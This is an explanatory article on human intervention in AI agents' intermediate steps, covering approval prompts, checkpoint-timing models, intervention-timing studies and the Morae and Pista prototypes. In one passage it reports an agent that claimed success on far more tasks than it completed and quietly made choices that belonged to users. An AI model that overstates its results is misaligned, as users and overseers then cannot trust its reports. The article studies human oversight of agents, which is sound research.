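# Letting users intervene in an AI agent's intermediate decisions: confirmation checkpoints, hints and corrections

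## Where a user can step in, and how the effect on the result is measured

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a booking service. When asked about flights to Lisbon, an agent may open an airline's website, compare fares, fill in the passenger form and pay, whereas a chatbot returns text. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a slightly wider definition (any compound software system that includes an AI model and acts within an environment), but in practice both definitions cover much the same products.

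Suppose a user types, "Book me a trip to Lisbon for the conference, 9 to 12 March, and keep the cost reasonable." The agent searches for flights and picks one, does the same for hotels, enters the traveller's details, pays and reports back. The whole attempt, from the instruction to the final result, is a *run*, which papers often call a trajectory. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a sequence of actions, each taken by either the agent or the human. This notation is convenient because it describes runs with and without user intervention in the same way.

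Most actions in a run, such as scrolling down a page, hardly matter to the user. Others shape the result, such as choosing between a 6 a.m. flight with a connection in Madrid and a direct one at noon for €90 more, or between a hotel beside the venue and one in the old town. These choices are *intermediate decisions*, and the instruction doesn't specify either one. If the agent takes "reasonable" to mean "cheapest", it is acting on an *inferred preference*, something it concludes the user wants although the user never said so.

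A bad guess of this kind does more harm in an agent than in a chatbot. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives three reasons: many actions are hard or impossible to reverse, later steps build on earlier assumptions, and the agent usually proceeds without recording that it made an assumption. For example, if an agent books a non-refundable flight that lands at 11 p.m., that also determines the first hotel night, and the user sees only a confirmation email.

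### Points of entry

The earliest place to step in is the plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that puts nearly every way to step in into one interface, using the example of an employee who books a shuttle to work. The agent writes its plan as a list of steps in plain language and starts only when the employee accepts it, so the employee can first supply the correct booking link and clarify the pick-up spot. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar plan mode, in which the user can approve the plan, edit it in a text editor, or send it back with requested changes. A plan for the Lisbon trip might contain the step "sort flights by price", which the user could strike out in seconds. The 6 a.m. departure could not appear in the plan, because the agent has not found that flight yet.

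Users can also decide in advance when the agent will pause. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists three settings for access to new websites, which are to ask every time, ask only if the address seems unsafe, or never ask. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 agent systems and identified six recurring design patterns, one of which is user-written rules of this sort. Defaults matter because many users presumably never change them. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for most Claude Code subscribers so that an automated check reviews actions in place of the user (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). According to Anthropic's documentation, this mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Users who keep the default therefore get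 fewer chances to intervene than under the older manual mode.

An *approval prompt* is narrower, because the user decides only whether one particular action may go ahead. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks before it confirms a booking or makes a payment, even on a website the user has already allowed. Magentic-UI's developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always brings up a prompt and scrolling never does. Clicks can have many different effects, so a language model decides whether each one needs a prompt. The weakness of approval prompts is that they come late. By the time the agent asks permission to pay for a flight, it has already chosen one, and a bare "no" gives it no indication of which flight would have been better.

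Sometimes the agent pauses with an open question instead. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, one agent stopped to ask which workflow the user preferred and offered a set of options. Some users in the collection stepped in unasked. One requested an update to a README file (the text that introduces a software project), saw the agent start running installation commands, stopped it, and repeated the original request word for word. Feng, Kim and colleagues distinguish this kind of interruption, which only halts the agent, from a *takeover*, in which the user performs some steps personally. Magentic-UI supports both. The employee pauses the agent, picks a different seat in its browser and lets it carry on. All of these interventions require someone to be watching at the right moment.

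The last opportunity is a review of the finished result. This may be good enough for edits to a text file, since the user can look through the changes and undo the bad ones, but it is a poor substitute for an earlier check when the agent is booking a paid flight. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should Users Check?* that most existing agents left confirmation to the end. Products have since changed. One agent they tested, ChatGPT agent, is no longer available, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page. OpenAI (2026) says that users of a newer agent, ChatGPT Work, can follow its progress, change its direction and approve its important actions.

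How many of these openings a product offers is separate from how capable its model is. Feng and colleagues base their account on this distinction and sort agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The same model could book the Lisbon trip with the user in any of these roles.

### From a yes to a takeover

At any given point of entry, users can contribute very different amounts. The table orders the possibilities roughly by how much they specify.

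| Intervention | In the Lisbon trip | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "No" at the payment page | What was wrong and what to do about it |
| Hint | "Look at the arrival time again" | Why the time is a problem, and the remedy |
| Stated preference | "I'd pay more for a direct flight" | Which flight fits |
| Correction of one value | "The return is on the 12th, not the 13th" | What else the new date changes |
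| Edited plan | The user puts the hotel search first and adds a price limit | How to carry out each step |
| Prescribed action | "Book the 12:10 direct flight, flexible fare" | Nothing about this step |
| Takeover | The user books the flight in the agent's browser | Only the steps that remain |

The order is only rough. A stated preference specifies less than a corrected date but applies more widely, because "I'd pay more for comfort" also bears on a hotel the agent has not started looking for. Real interfaces tend to offer a few of these levels. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes an experiment in which users had three choices at each step. They could let the agent's proposed action go ahead, give feedback that the agent used to work out a new proposal, or pick an action from a list and fill in its values by hand for the agent to execute exactly as specified.

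How much detail an intervention gives is also separate from its purpose. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compares the messages that people and language models sent when they stepped in on a student working through brain teasers. It classifies each message both by what it does for the student and by how much of the solution it gives away. Most of the messages steered the student off an unproductive path, which can be done with a small hint or by giving away the answer.

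### Private information and diagnosis

A user who intervenes can supply information that only they have, such as a budget, a dislike of early mornings, a password, or a colleague's plan to arrive on Tuesday and share a taxi. The user can also offer a *diagnosis*, which points out an error that the agent could in principle have found without help, such as a misread date or a hotel in Lisbon, Ohio, instead of Lisbon, Portugal.

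A stronger model, an automated test or a second run may also catch the wrong date, so the user's diagnosis has to be better than those alternatives. A better agent may guess the budget more accurately from past trips, but the user still has to supply it at some point. An experiment that shows large gains when users reveal a hidden preference is therefore weak evidence that they can spot an agent's mistakes, and vice versa.

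Published lists of reasons for stepping in often group together cases that this distinction separates. Guo and colleagues put two such cases under "preference misalignment". In one, participants realised that they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent going against their taste. That preference is private information that the user could not easily have supplied when approving a plan. In the other, the agent ignored a limit that the user had already given, such as shoes under $100. A user who repeats that limit is providing a diagnosis, since the agent already had the information.

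Mozannar and colleagues come closer to a clean separation when they explain why planning together might help. They distinguish between an unclear request, a clear request where the user knows a better method, and a user who is better at planning than the agent. Their example of the second case is a laptop charger that only the manufacturer's website officially sells. The agent could have looked this up, but it doesn't need to if the user already knows.

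Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian name three gaps that justify a pause, and the type of gap determines whether the agent should ask a person or first check for itself. If an instruction reads "give Sarah a bonus" and the company has several Sarahs, the agent lacks a specification and should ask which one is meant. If the next step creates a binding commitment that nobody has approved, the agent lacks authority and should ask for it. If the agent cannot tell whether its last action worked, they recommend that it run one limited check and hand over to a person only if the check fails.

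*Atria Dawn* (2026), an account of how 56 people built a language model with the help of agents, reports the kinds of human help given in 588 tasks that ran into a difficulty. People gave context or clarified requirements in 35.2% of these tasks, and diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 34.7%. They made partial edits in 3.2% and took over in 0.7%. These were AI developers, who are unusually well placed to diagnose an agent's errors. Travellers would probably help more often by supplying private information. Some of the context the developers gave may also have been material that the agent could have looked up.

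### Recoveries and disruptions

Any kind of intervention can make a run succeed that would have failed, or make a run fail that would have succeeded. The second effect is easy to overlook. For example, a user may change a date that was already right, or give a vague hint that leads the agent to drop a good flight.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, set out the accounting for both effects. In their experiments a second AI model interrupts the agent, but the arithmetic is the same when a user does it. Take N tasks, run the agent on each of them without intervention and again with it, and sort the tasks into four cells:

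| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without | A | C (recoveries) |
| Succeeds without | B (disruptions) | D |

Three rates follow from the table:

- The baseline failure rate is p = (A + C)/N.
- The recovery rate is r = C/(A + C), the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues.
- The disruption rate is d = B/(B + D), the share of succeeding runs that it spoils.

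Without intervention, B + D tasks succeed; with it, C + D do. The D cancels, which leaves a change in the success rate of (C − B)/N. Since C = p·r·N and B = (1 − p)·d·N,

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p·r exceeds (1 − p)·d, and collecting the terms in p gives the condition

p > d/(r + d).

An invented example shows how much the result depends on p. Suppose a checkpoint rescues 30% of the trips that would have gone wrong and spoils 10% of those that would have gone right. The threshold is then 0.10/0.40, or 25%. If the agent would fail on 40 trips out of 100 without the checkpoint, the checkpoint rescues 12 of them and spoils 6 of the other 60, so the success rate rises from 60% to 66%. If the agent would fail on only 10, the same checkpoint rescues 3 and spoils 9 of the other 90, so the success rate falls from 90% to 84%.

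If r and d stay the same, a checkpoint that helped last year's agent may harm this year's better one. But both rates are likely to change with the agent. A better agent's remaining failures may be harder to rescue, and it may also cope better with a clumsy correction. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so halving disruptions lowers it as much as doubling recoveries does, in the example from 25% to about 14%. An intervention that never causes disruptions has a threshold of zero and cannot lower the success rate. If disruptions are more frequent than recoveries (d greater than r), the threshold is above 50%, and the intervention can raise the success rate only for an agent that fails more often than it succeeds.

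An agent's results vary by chance, which makes an intervention's effect harder to measure. Vasudev and colleagues ran one agent three times on a set of 100 questions without any intervention, and it scored 74%, 71% and 66%. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on every task and runs twice without intervention, on average 60% of its failures will "recover" and 40% of its successes will be "disrupted" in the second run. The net change averages zero, but r and d taken separately suggest a large effect. Repeated runs help distinguish this random variation from the effect of an intervention. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning on an intervention. A pilot this small is easy to run, but with 50 tasks and a 10% failure rate, the estimate of r rests on five failures.

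Task success is also only one of the outcomes to measure. Checkpoints take the user's time and effort, though they may save both if they prevent a restart. A trip can follow the instruction exactly and still not be the one the user wanted. Success rates are worst at capturing avoided harm. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point to graders for web agents that give the same zero to an agent that holds back and to one that leaks a credit card number. If a user blocks the payment for a wrong flight and the agent then books nothing, the trip counts as a failure, just as it would have without the intervention, even though the user avoided paying for the wrong ticket.

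## How often an agent should stop: models of timing and their tests

Whether a checkpoint is worth having depends on how often the agent would go wrong without it. For whole runs, the condition is p > d/(r + d). A condition of the same form for single decisions dates from 1999, when the agents were helpers inside office software.

### Act, ask or stay silent

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) models when an agent should stop to ask, using LookOut, a Microsoft prototype inside the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something because of it. It could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or fill in an appointment.

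Call the probability that the user wants the action q. There are four possible outcomes (act or wait, wanted or unwanted), and each has a utility between 0 and 1. The system should act when the expected utility of acting is higher:

q·u(act, wanted) + (1 − q)·u(act, unwanted) > q·u(wait, wanted) + (1 − q)·u(wait, unwanted).

Let B be the benefit of a wanted action, u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted), and H the harm of an unwanted one, u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). If both are positive, the inequality becomes

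q > H/(B + H).

Asking is a third option, usually a bit worse than doing what the user wanted and a lot better than doing something they didn't want. In an example with invented utilities, a wanted appointment is worth 1 and an unwanted one 0. Silence is worth 1 if the user wanted nothing and 0.4 if they have to make the appointment by hand. With only these two options, LookOut should act once q passes 62.5%. If it can also ask, and a question is worth 0.9 to a user who wanted the appointment and 0.8 to one who did not, LookOut should stay silent below about 29%, ask between 29% and 89%, and act above 89%. If questions are annoying enough to take another 0.3 off both values, asking is never the best option, however unsure the system is.

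The thresholds also depend on the situation. An unwanted window does more harm to someone concentrating on other work, so the threshold for opening one should be higher then. LookOut let users specify the utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

Recent work applies the same reasoning to language-model agents. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weigh the expected gain from an answer against the effort of giving it. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four domains, including flight booking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also considers that the user may be able to correct the agent afterwards. If correcting it is easy, acting straight away may be better than asking, even when the agent is unsure.

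Horvitz's rule suits a question like "would this user accept the 6 a.m. flight?", where the agent can list the outcomes and put rough values on them. It helps much less in deciding whether to stop after step 7 of a 30-step run in which nothing looks particularly doubtful. The value of that stop depends on how many steps have gone unchecked, how much later work would depend on them, and when the next check is due. A check at step 7 also makes a check at step 8 less useful. In principle the utilities could include all of this, but someone would have to calculate them for the whole chain, as Zhou and colleagues do.

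### How people look for an agent's mistakes

In an initial observational study, eight people supervised real agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. They checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the other four.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. They could take control of the agent's screen, but six still did not know when to look. Checking every step was also unpopular, and one participant would rather have done the task themselves. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. For example, an agent's log recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

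Most participants followed the same four steps. They looked at the final screenshot (confirmation). If it was wrong, they went back to the beginning and read forward to the first bad step (diagnosis). They told the agent what to fix (correction), then waited while it repeated the work from that point (redo). All 40 trials included a confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction.

In five trials, participants failed to identify an error. Three were in Overcooked, where participants saw that the outcome was wrong but could not find where the error had started. The other two were hotel bookings, where it was unclear what counted as an error because the agent sometimes picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links.

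### The model

Zhou and colleagues turn this cycle into a formula for the user's expected time. They assume that an output is clearly right or wrong, and that the user does not know the task well enough to go straight to the step likely to be at fault. They also assume that an uncorrected error spoils everything after it, and that once the user has approved a step, all the steps before it count as correct.

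The first assumption excludes much of the Lisbon trip. The model fits a misread return date well, but it doesn't fit the choice between a cheap hotel and a well-placed one, because whether the agent chose wrongly depends on a preference the user may not have stated. In the terms used earlier, the model covers diagnosis and largely leaves out private information.

In the general version every step can have its own accuracy and its own times. If all steps are alike, five quantities are enough:

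- a, the probability that the agent gets a step right, given that everything before it was right
- c, the time to confirm the state at a checkpoint
- s, the time to inspect one step during diagnosis
- f, the time to tell the agent what to fix
- w, the time the agent needs to redo one step

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The expected time from here to a correct result is

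T(i, j) = c + a^(j−i)·V(j) + Σ a^(m−i−1)·(1 − a)·[(m − i)·s + f + (j − m + 1)·w + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over m from i + 1 to j, and V(k) is the expected remaining time from verified step k if all later checkpoints are in the best places. V is zero once the user has verified the last step.

The check always takes the user time c. With probability a^(j−i), every step since the last check was right, and the run carries on from j. Otherwise, the first error is at some step m. The user inspects the m − i steps through m and states the fix, and the agent redoes everything from m to j. The run then continues from m − 1, the last step known to be good, and the redone steps can fail again. The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the task, which takes the same time under any schedule.

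The algorithm places checkpoints by working backwards from the end, where a check is compulsory. For each possible starting point, it computes T for every candidate next checkpoint and keeps the one with the lowest T. The correction time f doesn't affect the placement, because someone has to explain each error once, no matter when it is found.

### A worked case

The values for the image-editing task are 12 steps, 91% accuracy per step, 10 seconds to confirm, 3 seconds to inspect a step and 10 seconds to redo one. Putting them into the formula, without the correction time, gives these expected times in seconds (rounded):

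| Checkpoints | Confirming | Diagnosing | Redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 132 | 4 | 12 | 147 |
| After every fourth step | 42 | 8 | 30 | 80 |
| Only at the end | 22 | 17 | 77 | 116 |

The expected number of errors to fix is the same in each row, 12 × 0.09/0.91, or about 1.2. The rows differ in how much work the agent has built on an error before somebody notices it. Confirming every step takes so much time that it is worse than a single check at the end.

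The exact interval between checks hardly matters. Checking every third step takes 82 seconds and every sixth step 84. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their schedules with randomly placed checkpoints in 5,000 simulated runs per schedule. Runs took longer with too few or too many checkpoints, but the optimised schedule was only slightly faster than random checkpoints at the best rate. So most of the benefit comes from having roughly the right number of checks.

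Checkpoint placement should matter more when accuracy varies along the run. In one simulation, the agent was right 75% of the time on four steps in the middle and at least 90% of the time elsewhere, and the algorithm concentrated its checkpoints in that middle stretch. Checkpoints end up further apart when confirming takes longer, or when diagnosing or redoing takes less time.

The best number of checks falls quickly as agents improve. In a 16-step version of the image task, the best schedule had a checkpoint after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower, but only a final check when accuracy was 99%. In the 12-step case above, an extra check halfway through takes about as much time as it saves when the agent is 98% accurate per step. An agent that accurate still gets about one run in five wrong, so a single check at the end can be the fastest schedule well before the agent is reliable.

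### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedules with a single check at the end. Each of 48 participants, recruited from a university community, used both arrangements in shopping, image editing and Overcooked. The simulated agent worked at a fixed speed and made prepared mistakes taken from real agent failures, such as not replacing an item that was out of stock. When a participant marked the first wrong step, the agent redid the work from there.

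Intermediate checks cut the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%. The saving was 17.44% for shopping, 15.64% for Overcooked and 7.46% for image editing. It came almost entirely from early mistakes:

| Where the error was | Change in total time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early | about 29% less |
| Middle | about 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

The formula predicts this. If the mistake is in one of the last steps, there is little work to redo and the earlier checks have found nothing.

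Participants liked the intermediate checks even more than the timings would suggest. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred them, 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 2 had no preference. Most did not feel that the checks broke up their work. Each confirmation was 38% shorter on average because there were fewer new steps to consider. Several people said the late check was disorienting because they could see that something was wrong but did not know where to start looking.

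The 13.54% figure comes only from runs with a planted error. (Participants also saw one error-free run, so that they would not expect a mistake every time.) On an error-free run, intermediate checks can only add time. For image editing, they saved 17 seconds when there was an error. If two extra checks on an error-free run add 10 to 20 seconds, the checks save time on average only when the share of runs with an error exceeds a break-even point between 36% and 53%. At the accuracy assumed in the experiment, 68% of runs would contain an error, but a better agent's share could easily fall below the break-even point.

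The agent's own execution took up 78% of the total time, and the model counts the wait for redone steps as the user's time. This is fair if the user sits and watches. If they do something else, most of the redo column in the worked case no longer counts, leaving 135 seconds of the user's attention for checking every step, 50 for every fourth step and 39 for the end only. A single final check then takes the least of the user's time. Intermediate checks would also interrupt whatever else the user was doing, which the model does not count. They may still be worthwhile because they save money and computing power on rework.

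Irreversible mistakes, such as a wrong non-refundable booking, do harm beyond lost time. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the model to cover money and risk, and requiring checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. For the Lisbon trip, that would mean a check before payment even if the time-saving schedule had none there.

### If users miss errors

The experiment measures how quickly people reach a correct result. Both the model and the simulated agent are built on the assumption that errors get repaired once the user reaches them, so time is the only outcome to compare. The results do not include a recovery rate or a disruption rate, and they cannot show whether intermediate checks make more runs succeed.

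People do miss errors, as the formative study showed. Suppose users catch a mistake 80% of the time when they reach the relevant checkpoint, and never reopen a step they have approved. In the 12-step image task, checks then raise the share of runs that end correctly from 32% to 79%. This share is the same whether the user checks every step, every fourth step or only at the end, because each error gets one chance of being caught. The schedule affects only the time taken.

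More frequent checks could still improve the result in two ways. Users might notice at a later checkpoint an error they missed earlier, and could correct it if the interface let them reopen approved steps. Shorter stretches of work may also be easier to inspect. If the detection rate rose to 90%, 89% of runs would end correctly. But frequent prompts might instead lead people to approve steps without checking them, and at a detection rate of 60%, only 63% of runs would end correctly. The shorter confirmations in the experiment could reflect either more efficient or less careful checking.

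Under the model's fourth assumption, missing an error at a checkpoint is also worse than missing it in a single final review. Once the user has approved step 4, they start looking for the cause of a later problem at step 5. If the mistake was at step 3, they are searching in the wrong place.

### Is there a right moment to interrupt?

A schedule based on average error rates ignores what happens in a particular run. Ideally, the agent would stop when it starts to go wrong. To build or test a trigger that does this, researchers need a record of when the agent should have stopped, and the obvious way to get one is to ask people.

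In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three annotators reviewed a 56-action run in which an agent fixed a bug in astropy, an astronomy software library. For each action, they marked whether they would have told the agent to pause, reflect on its approach or clarify something. They had been told that interventions should be rare.

The three raters flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. Only six actions were flagged by two raters, and none by all three. Their agreement on where to intervene was 0.047 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.667. The best-matched pair reached 0.349 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters, and the worst pair agreed less than expected by chance. Agreement on the kind of intervention was also low. It was highest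 for "reflect", at 0.226, and below chance for "clarify".

These numbers are very rough because they come from a single run with three annotators. The measure is also strict, since annotators who step in at actions 42 and 44 count as disagreeing even if they noticed the same problem. Using such labels as the standard is also a problem because the agent in this run eventually fixed the bug on its own. It didn't need an interruption to succeed, though one could have reduced wasted effort or sent the agent off course.

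The automatic triggers also did poorly. One group of triggers used a simulated emotional state, in which the agent's errors raised a "frustration" score and a high score triggered an intervention. Over five runs, these triggers fired on between 39% and 83% of all actions, too often to show when to intervene. Modgil first attributed this to agents that struggle without recovering, but later withdrew the explanation. A fault had stopped the score from fading over time, and none of the rules based on the agent's behaviour could lower it. The reported firing rates are still correct, but they reflect the scoring system more than the agents' behaviour.

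In a follow-up, *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) let the score fade and replayed 20 runs at different speeds. The frustration trigger still fired almost constantly when actions were at most a second apart, and almost never when they were a minute or more apart. A redesigned trigger, which fires only when the score first crosses the threshold, fired no more than three times per run but still did not match the moments that people had marked.

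Language models did not do much better as judges of the original run. A small model never called for an intervention. Larger ones did, but their best F1 score against the main annotator's labels was 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier attempt with the same configuration scored 0.55, so the score is unstable. Because the labels are so inconsistent, it is hard to tell a bad trigger from one that disagrees with a particular annotator.

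Triggers based on the agent's own uncertainty do not need these labels, and developers can judge them by whether stopping there improves the result. Developers could also learn when a particular user tends to step in, rather than look for a moment that suits everyone.

### Users who want different amounts of confirmation

Some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes users who want to confirm every action, those who want to confirm related actions as a group, and those who want the agent to proceed without asking for confirmation. These are 3 of the 31 preference settings in its test environment. Others cover, for example, whether the agent should ask all its questions at once.

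A language model played the user and expressed its assigned preference only indirectly, for instance by becoming impatient when the agent asked for confirmation. Four agent models did the same tasks with and without a sample of earlier interactions that they could use to infer the preference. With the sample, their average score for fitting the user's preferred style rose from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5, a gain of 18.5%. The gain ranged from 4.1% for Kimi K2 to 32.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. All four models also used tools more accurately with the sample.

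So agents can learn at least some of these preferences from past behaviour, but how much they learn is less certain. The agents with the history also received different instructions, including a warning against unnecessary messages, which could have raised their scores by itself. The same four models acted as judges. Five volunteers who rated 20 of the interactions broadly agreed with them, but nobody in the study was using an agent for a task of their own. The researchers designed the three kinds of user, so the results do not show how common each kind is.

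One person may want different amounts of confirmation for different tasks. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment wanted more checks for important tasks, such as planning a trip, and fewer for trivial ones, such as buying groceries. But the agent often made mistakes in the shopping task, so according to the model, frequent checks would have saved the most time there, even though people thought them unnecessary.

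The timing model could represent a dislike of interruptions as a larger penalty for each confirmation, which would move the checkpoints further apart. A user who insists on approving every action is harder to represent. Li and colleagues describe this user as valuing safety and awareness of what the agent is doing over speed, but minimising time takes neither into account.

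## Prototypes that show users what the agent has inferred and ask them to confirm it

To help a user choose between two acceptable flights, the agent has to stop at a good moment and present its guess in a form the user can accept or reject.

### From a vague request to a question

Getting from "keep the cost reasonable" to something the user can confirm takes five steps.

1. The agent notices that several options fit. This is easy to miss because nothing goes wrong: if the agent sorts by price, some flight comes first and the agent can click on it. A booking form may also fill in details that the user never mentioned, such as a fare without checked luggage.
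2. It infers what the user probably wants from the wording of the request, earlier trips or what most travellers do. For a short conference trip, it might guess that the user would pay somewhat more for a direct flight.
3. It shows its guess next to the alternatives, with the differences that matter: direct at noon for €210, or via Madrid at 6 a.m. for €120.
4. It takes the answer, which may be one of the options, a changed value, or something that was not on the list, such as flying the evening before.
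5. It carries on with the answer as a new constraint, and some agents store it for later trips.

After the second step, the agent may decide that its guess is safe enough to act on without asking, by a rule like Horvitz's.

### Morae: pausing when several options fit

*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser agent for blind and low-vision people that focuses on the first step. These users have more to lose than most when an agent chooses for them, because someone who relies on a screen reader may learn only what the agent reports and miss other products on the page that a sighted person may glimpse.

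Before building Morae, the researchers asked four blind or low-vision people to use an existing agent, TaxyAI, for a week. The participants made 576 requests that the websites could have fulfilled. TaxyAI reported success on 484 of them but had succeeded on 189. In 113 of the other 295, it had made a plain error, such as adding the "cheapest" item without sorting by price. In the remaining 182, it had made a choice that the user should have made. In 107 of these, the request was too vague or left out something necessary, such as travel dates, and in 75, several options fitted equally well. For example, one participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several flavours at the same price without mentioning the others.

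Follow-up interviews showed that participants had not known they had a choice in 95% of the ambiguous cases. The figure is rough because it comes from four people who each did a few tasks. But it suggests a limit on interventions that depend on the user speaking up, because users can't object to a choice they don't know about.

Morae extends TaxyAI with a check before each step. The underlying model, GPT-4o, first separates its planned actions into critical and non-critical ones. An action is critical if it involves a preference the user has stated, or if it brings up information needed to judge whether the request is ambiguous. The model then writes questions for itself, such as whether more than one product meets the request, and answers each with "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important". Any "yes" counts as an ambiguity. It also judges whether it has gathered enough detail for the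 user to make an informed choice. The rule for what to do next is:

- If critical actions remain, carry them out.
- If there is an ambiguity and enough detail, pause and ask.
- If there is an ambiguity but not enough detail, gather more.
- If there is no ambiguity, continue.

Morae sorts the sparkling waters by price before it asks the user to choose, because dozens of products may fit the request and a question about all of them would be useless. After sorting, only the cheapest few are left. When Morae pauses, it plays a tone and generates a small form with labelled headings and, for example, buttons showing each flavour and its rating. If the user has left out travel dates or a ticket type, the form lists the missing details and their default values.

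Peng and colleagues tested the pausing rule on 128 ambiguous tasks and 128 clear ones. An agent succeeded on an ambiguous task if it paused at exactly the step that human annotators had marked. On a clear task, it had to finish without pausing.

| | Success on ambiguous tasks | Success on clear tasks | Share of needed pauses made | Share of pauses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxyAI told to pause when preferences are unclear | 18.0% | 33.1% | 18.6% | 60.0% |
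| OpenAI's Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 69.8% | 59.7% |

Simply telling an agent to pause when it is unsure had very little effect. Morae did much better, although two in five of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong step.

Morae's overall lead over Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, was small (55.2% against 53.1%) and depends on the even split between ambiguous and clear tasks. Morae scored 14.8 points higher than Operator on the ambiguous tasks and 10.7 points lower on the clear ones, so it leads only if more than 42% of tasks are ambiguous. In the field study, annotators found an ambiguity in 38% of the runs that TaxyAI reported as complete. With that mix, Operator would have been slightly ahead. Operator's training for this kind of work probably explains part of the gap on clear tasks, so a better underlying agent with Morae's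 pausing rule might beat both.

### What happened when people used Morae

The user study had ten blind or low-vision participants, aged 28 to 55, with extensive experience of screen readers. They tried nine tasks on a shopping site, a calendar and a document editor, with each of three agents. The figures are averages per participant.

| | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.60 | 3.90 | 5.50 |
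| Choices that matched the participant's preferences | 1.92 | 2.98 | 4.03 |
| Time (seconds) | 55.7 | 86.6 | 129.4 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 3.20 | 5.60 | 6.50 |

Morae took about 50% longer than Operator, mostly because it asked people to choose. But if the times are averages over all nine attempts, the time spent per completed task was similar, at about 193 seconds for TaxyAI, 200 for Operator and 212 for Morae.

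Participants' final choices also varied more with Morae. Peng and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if everyone ends up with the same option and rises as choices spread out. It was 0.22 with TaxyAI, 0.86 with Operator and 1.58 with Morae. The participants wanted different things, so no single default would have suited them all.

The study can't show how much of the gain came from the pauses, because Morae also played sounds for each action, confirmed the outcome and gave instructions suited to the participant's screen reader. Operator streamed images of a remote browser that screen readers could not read. The comparison with TaxyAI is closer, because Morae extends it and both ran on GPT-4o, but TaxyAI also lacked the extra feedback. Testing a version of Morae with the feedback but without the pauses would have separated the two effects.

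All ten participants preferred Morae, but some wanted changes. One wanted the agent to show how confident it was in its suggested options, to help them decide when to interrupt and check the page themselves. Another was happy to let the agent proceed alone but thought others would want more frequent pauses. Peng and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no pausing rule with a score for each step and a threshold for each user, with a lower threshold for payments than for scrolling. Displaying a confidence score would help only if the score were accurate, because a user who sees "90% sure" next to a bad guess is probably less likely to check further.

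### Pista: decisions the user can edit

Pista, a prototype that runs inside Microsoft Excel, pauses at every step that changes data or a calculation and at every decision that affects later steps, even when nothing is ambiguous. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues designed it after watching eight people use a simpler version (*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, 2026). Three had trouble putting their requirements into the first prompt, and five hesitated to correct a step because they could not predict what else would change.

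Before it starts, Pista shows an overview of its planned actions and a list of decisions it has inferred, such as how to handle missing values. The user can add, remove, reorder or rewrite these. At each step, Pista displays an explanation, the formula it used, and the cells the formula reads and fills. It also suggests questions the user might ask and edits they might want, because participants in the first study often didn't know what to check.

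If the user edits a step that later steps depend on, Pista redoes the later steps in a new branch and keeps the old one, so the user can switch between them and compare the results. This helps with preferences as well as errors, because someone who can't decide between two ways of grouping the data can look at both. An agent could do the same for the Lisbon trip by planning two complete itineraries before paying for either.

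Sabouri and colleagues tested Pista with 16 people aged 21 to 31, twelve of them graduate students. Each did one 15-minute task with Pista and another with the same agent without these features, which made all its changes directly and then summarised them. One task was to fill in a price column with a lookup formula, summarise the costs and colour-code the results. Each task had five requirements, and the success rate was the share the participant met. The researchers also counted prompts and the problems people found, collected ratings, and asked participants to explain what the agent had done and why. They scored these explanations by counting mentions of details such as a procedure, the reason for a change or a specific formula.

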